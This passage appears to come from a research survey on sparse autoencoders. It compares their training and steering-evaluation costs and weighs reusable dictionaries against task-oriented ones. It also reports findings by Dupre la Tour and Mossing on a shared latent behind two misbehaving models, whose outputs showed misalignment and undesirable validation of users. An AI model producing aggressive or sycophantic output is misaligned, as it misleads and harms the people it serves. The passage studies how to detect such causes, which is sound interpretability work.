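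That steering test can take far longer than training the SAE. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study of 90 SAEs, lists the running times on two A800 GPUs. Training 30 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B took about 17 hours, or 34 minutes each. Evaluating the steering of 100 latents took about 15 hours for each SAE, plus $5 for the language model that judged the answers. For Gemma-2-9B, training took about 2 hours per SAE and evaluation about 23 hours.

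Braun and colleagues found that a task loss made training up to 3.5 times as long. At 3.5 times, it would add about 85 minutes for Gemma-2-2B, which is little compared with 15 hours of evaluation. The extra time would matter more for larger models and for SAEs trained on billions of tokens.

The main advantage of an ordinary SAE is that researchers can reuse it. They train it once, or not at all if someone has already published an SAE for the model, and then only need to select features for each new behaviour. A task-oriented SAE may need retraining for each behaviour, although SLIM covered eight molecular properties with one SAE. Researchers can also easily add directions for new concepts, using methods such as the difference of means and ReFT-r1, without changing the existing ones, but they have to think of each concept first.

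An ordinary dictionary can reveal a cause that nobody had thought of. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found that the same latent ranked first for both of their misbehaving models. The texts that most activated it were political arguments, and steering with it produced provocative, aggressive writing. Adding it to well-behaved models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent they tested. A difference of means for either behaviour would have given a single direction, without showing that the two behaviours shared a cause.

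An SAE trained with labels for the two behaviours might also have missed this connection, by giving each behaviour its own latent. This is less likely with an output loss that uses no labels, because the loss doesn't specify which concepts to separate.
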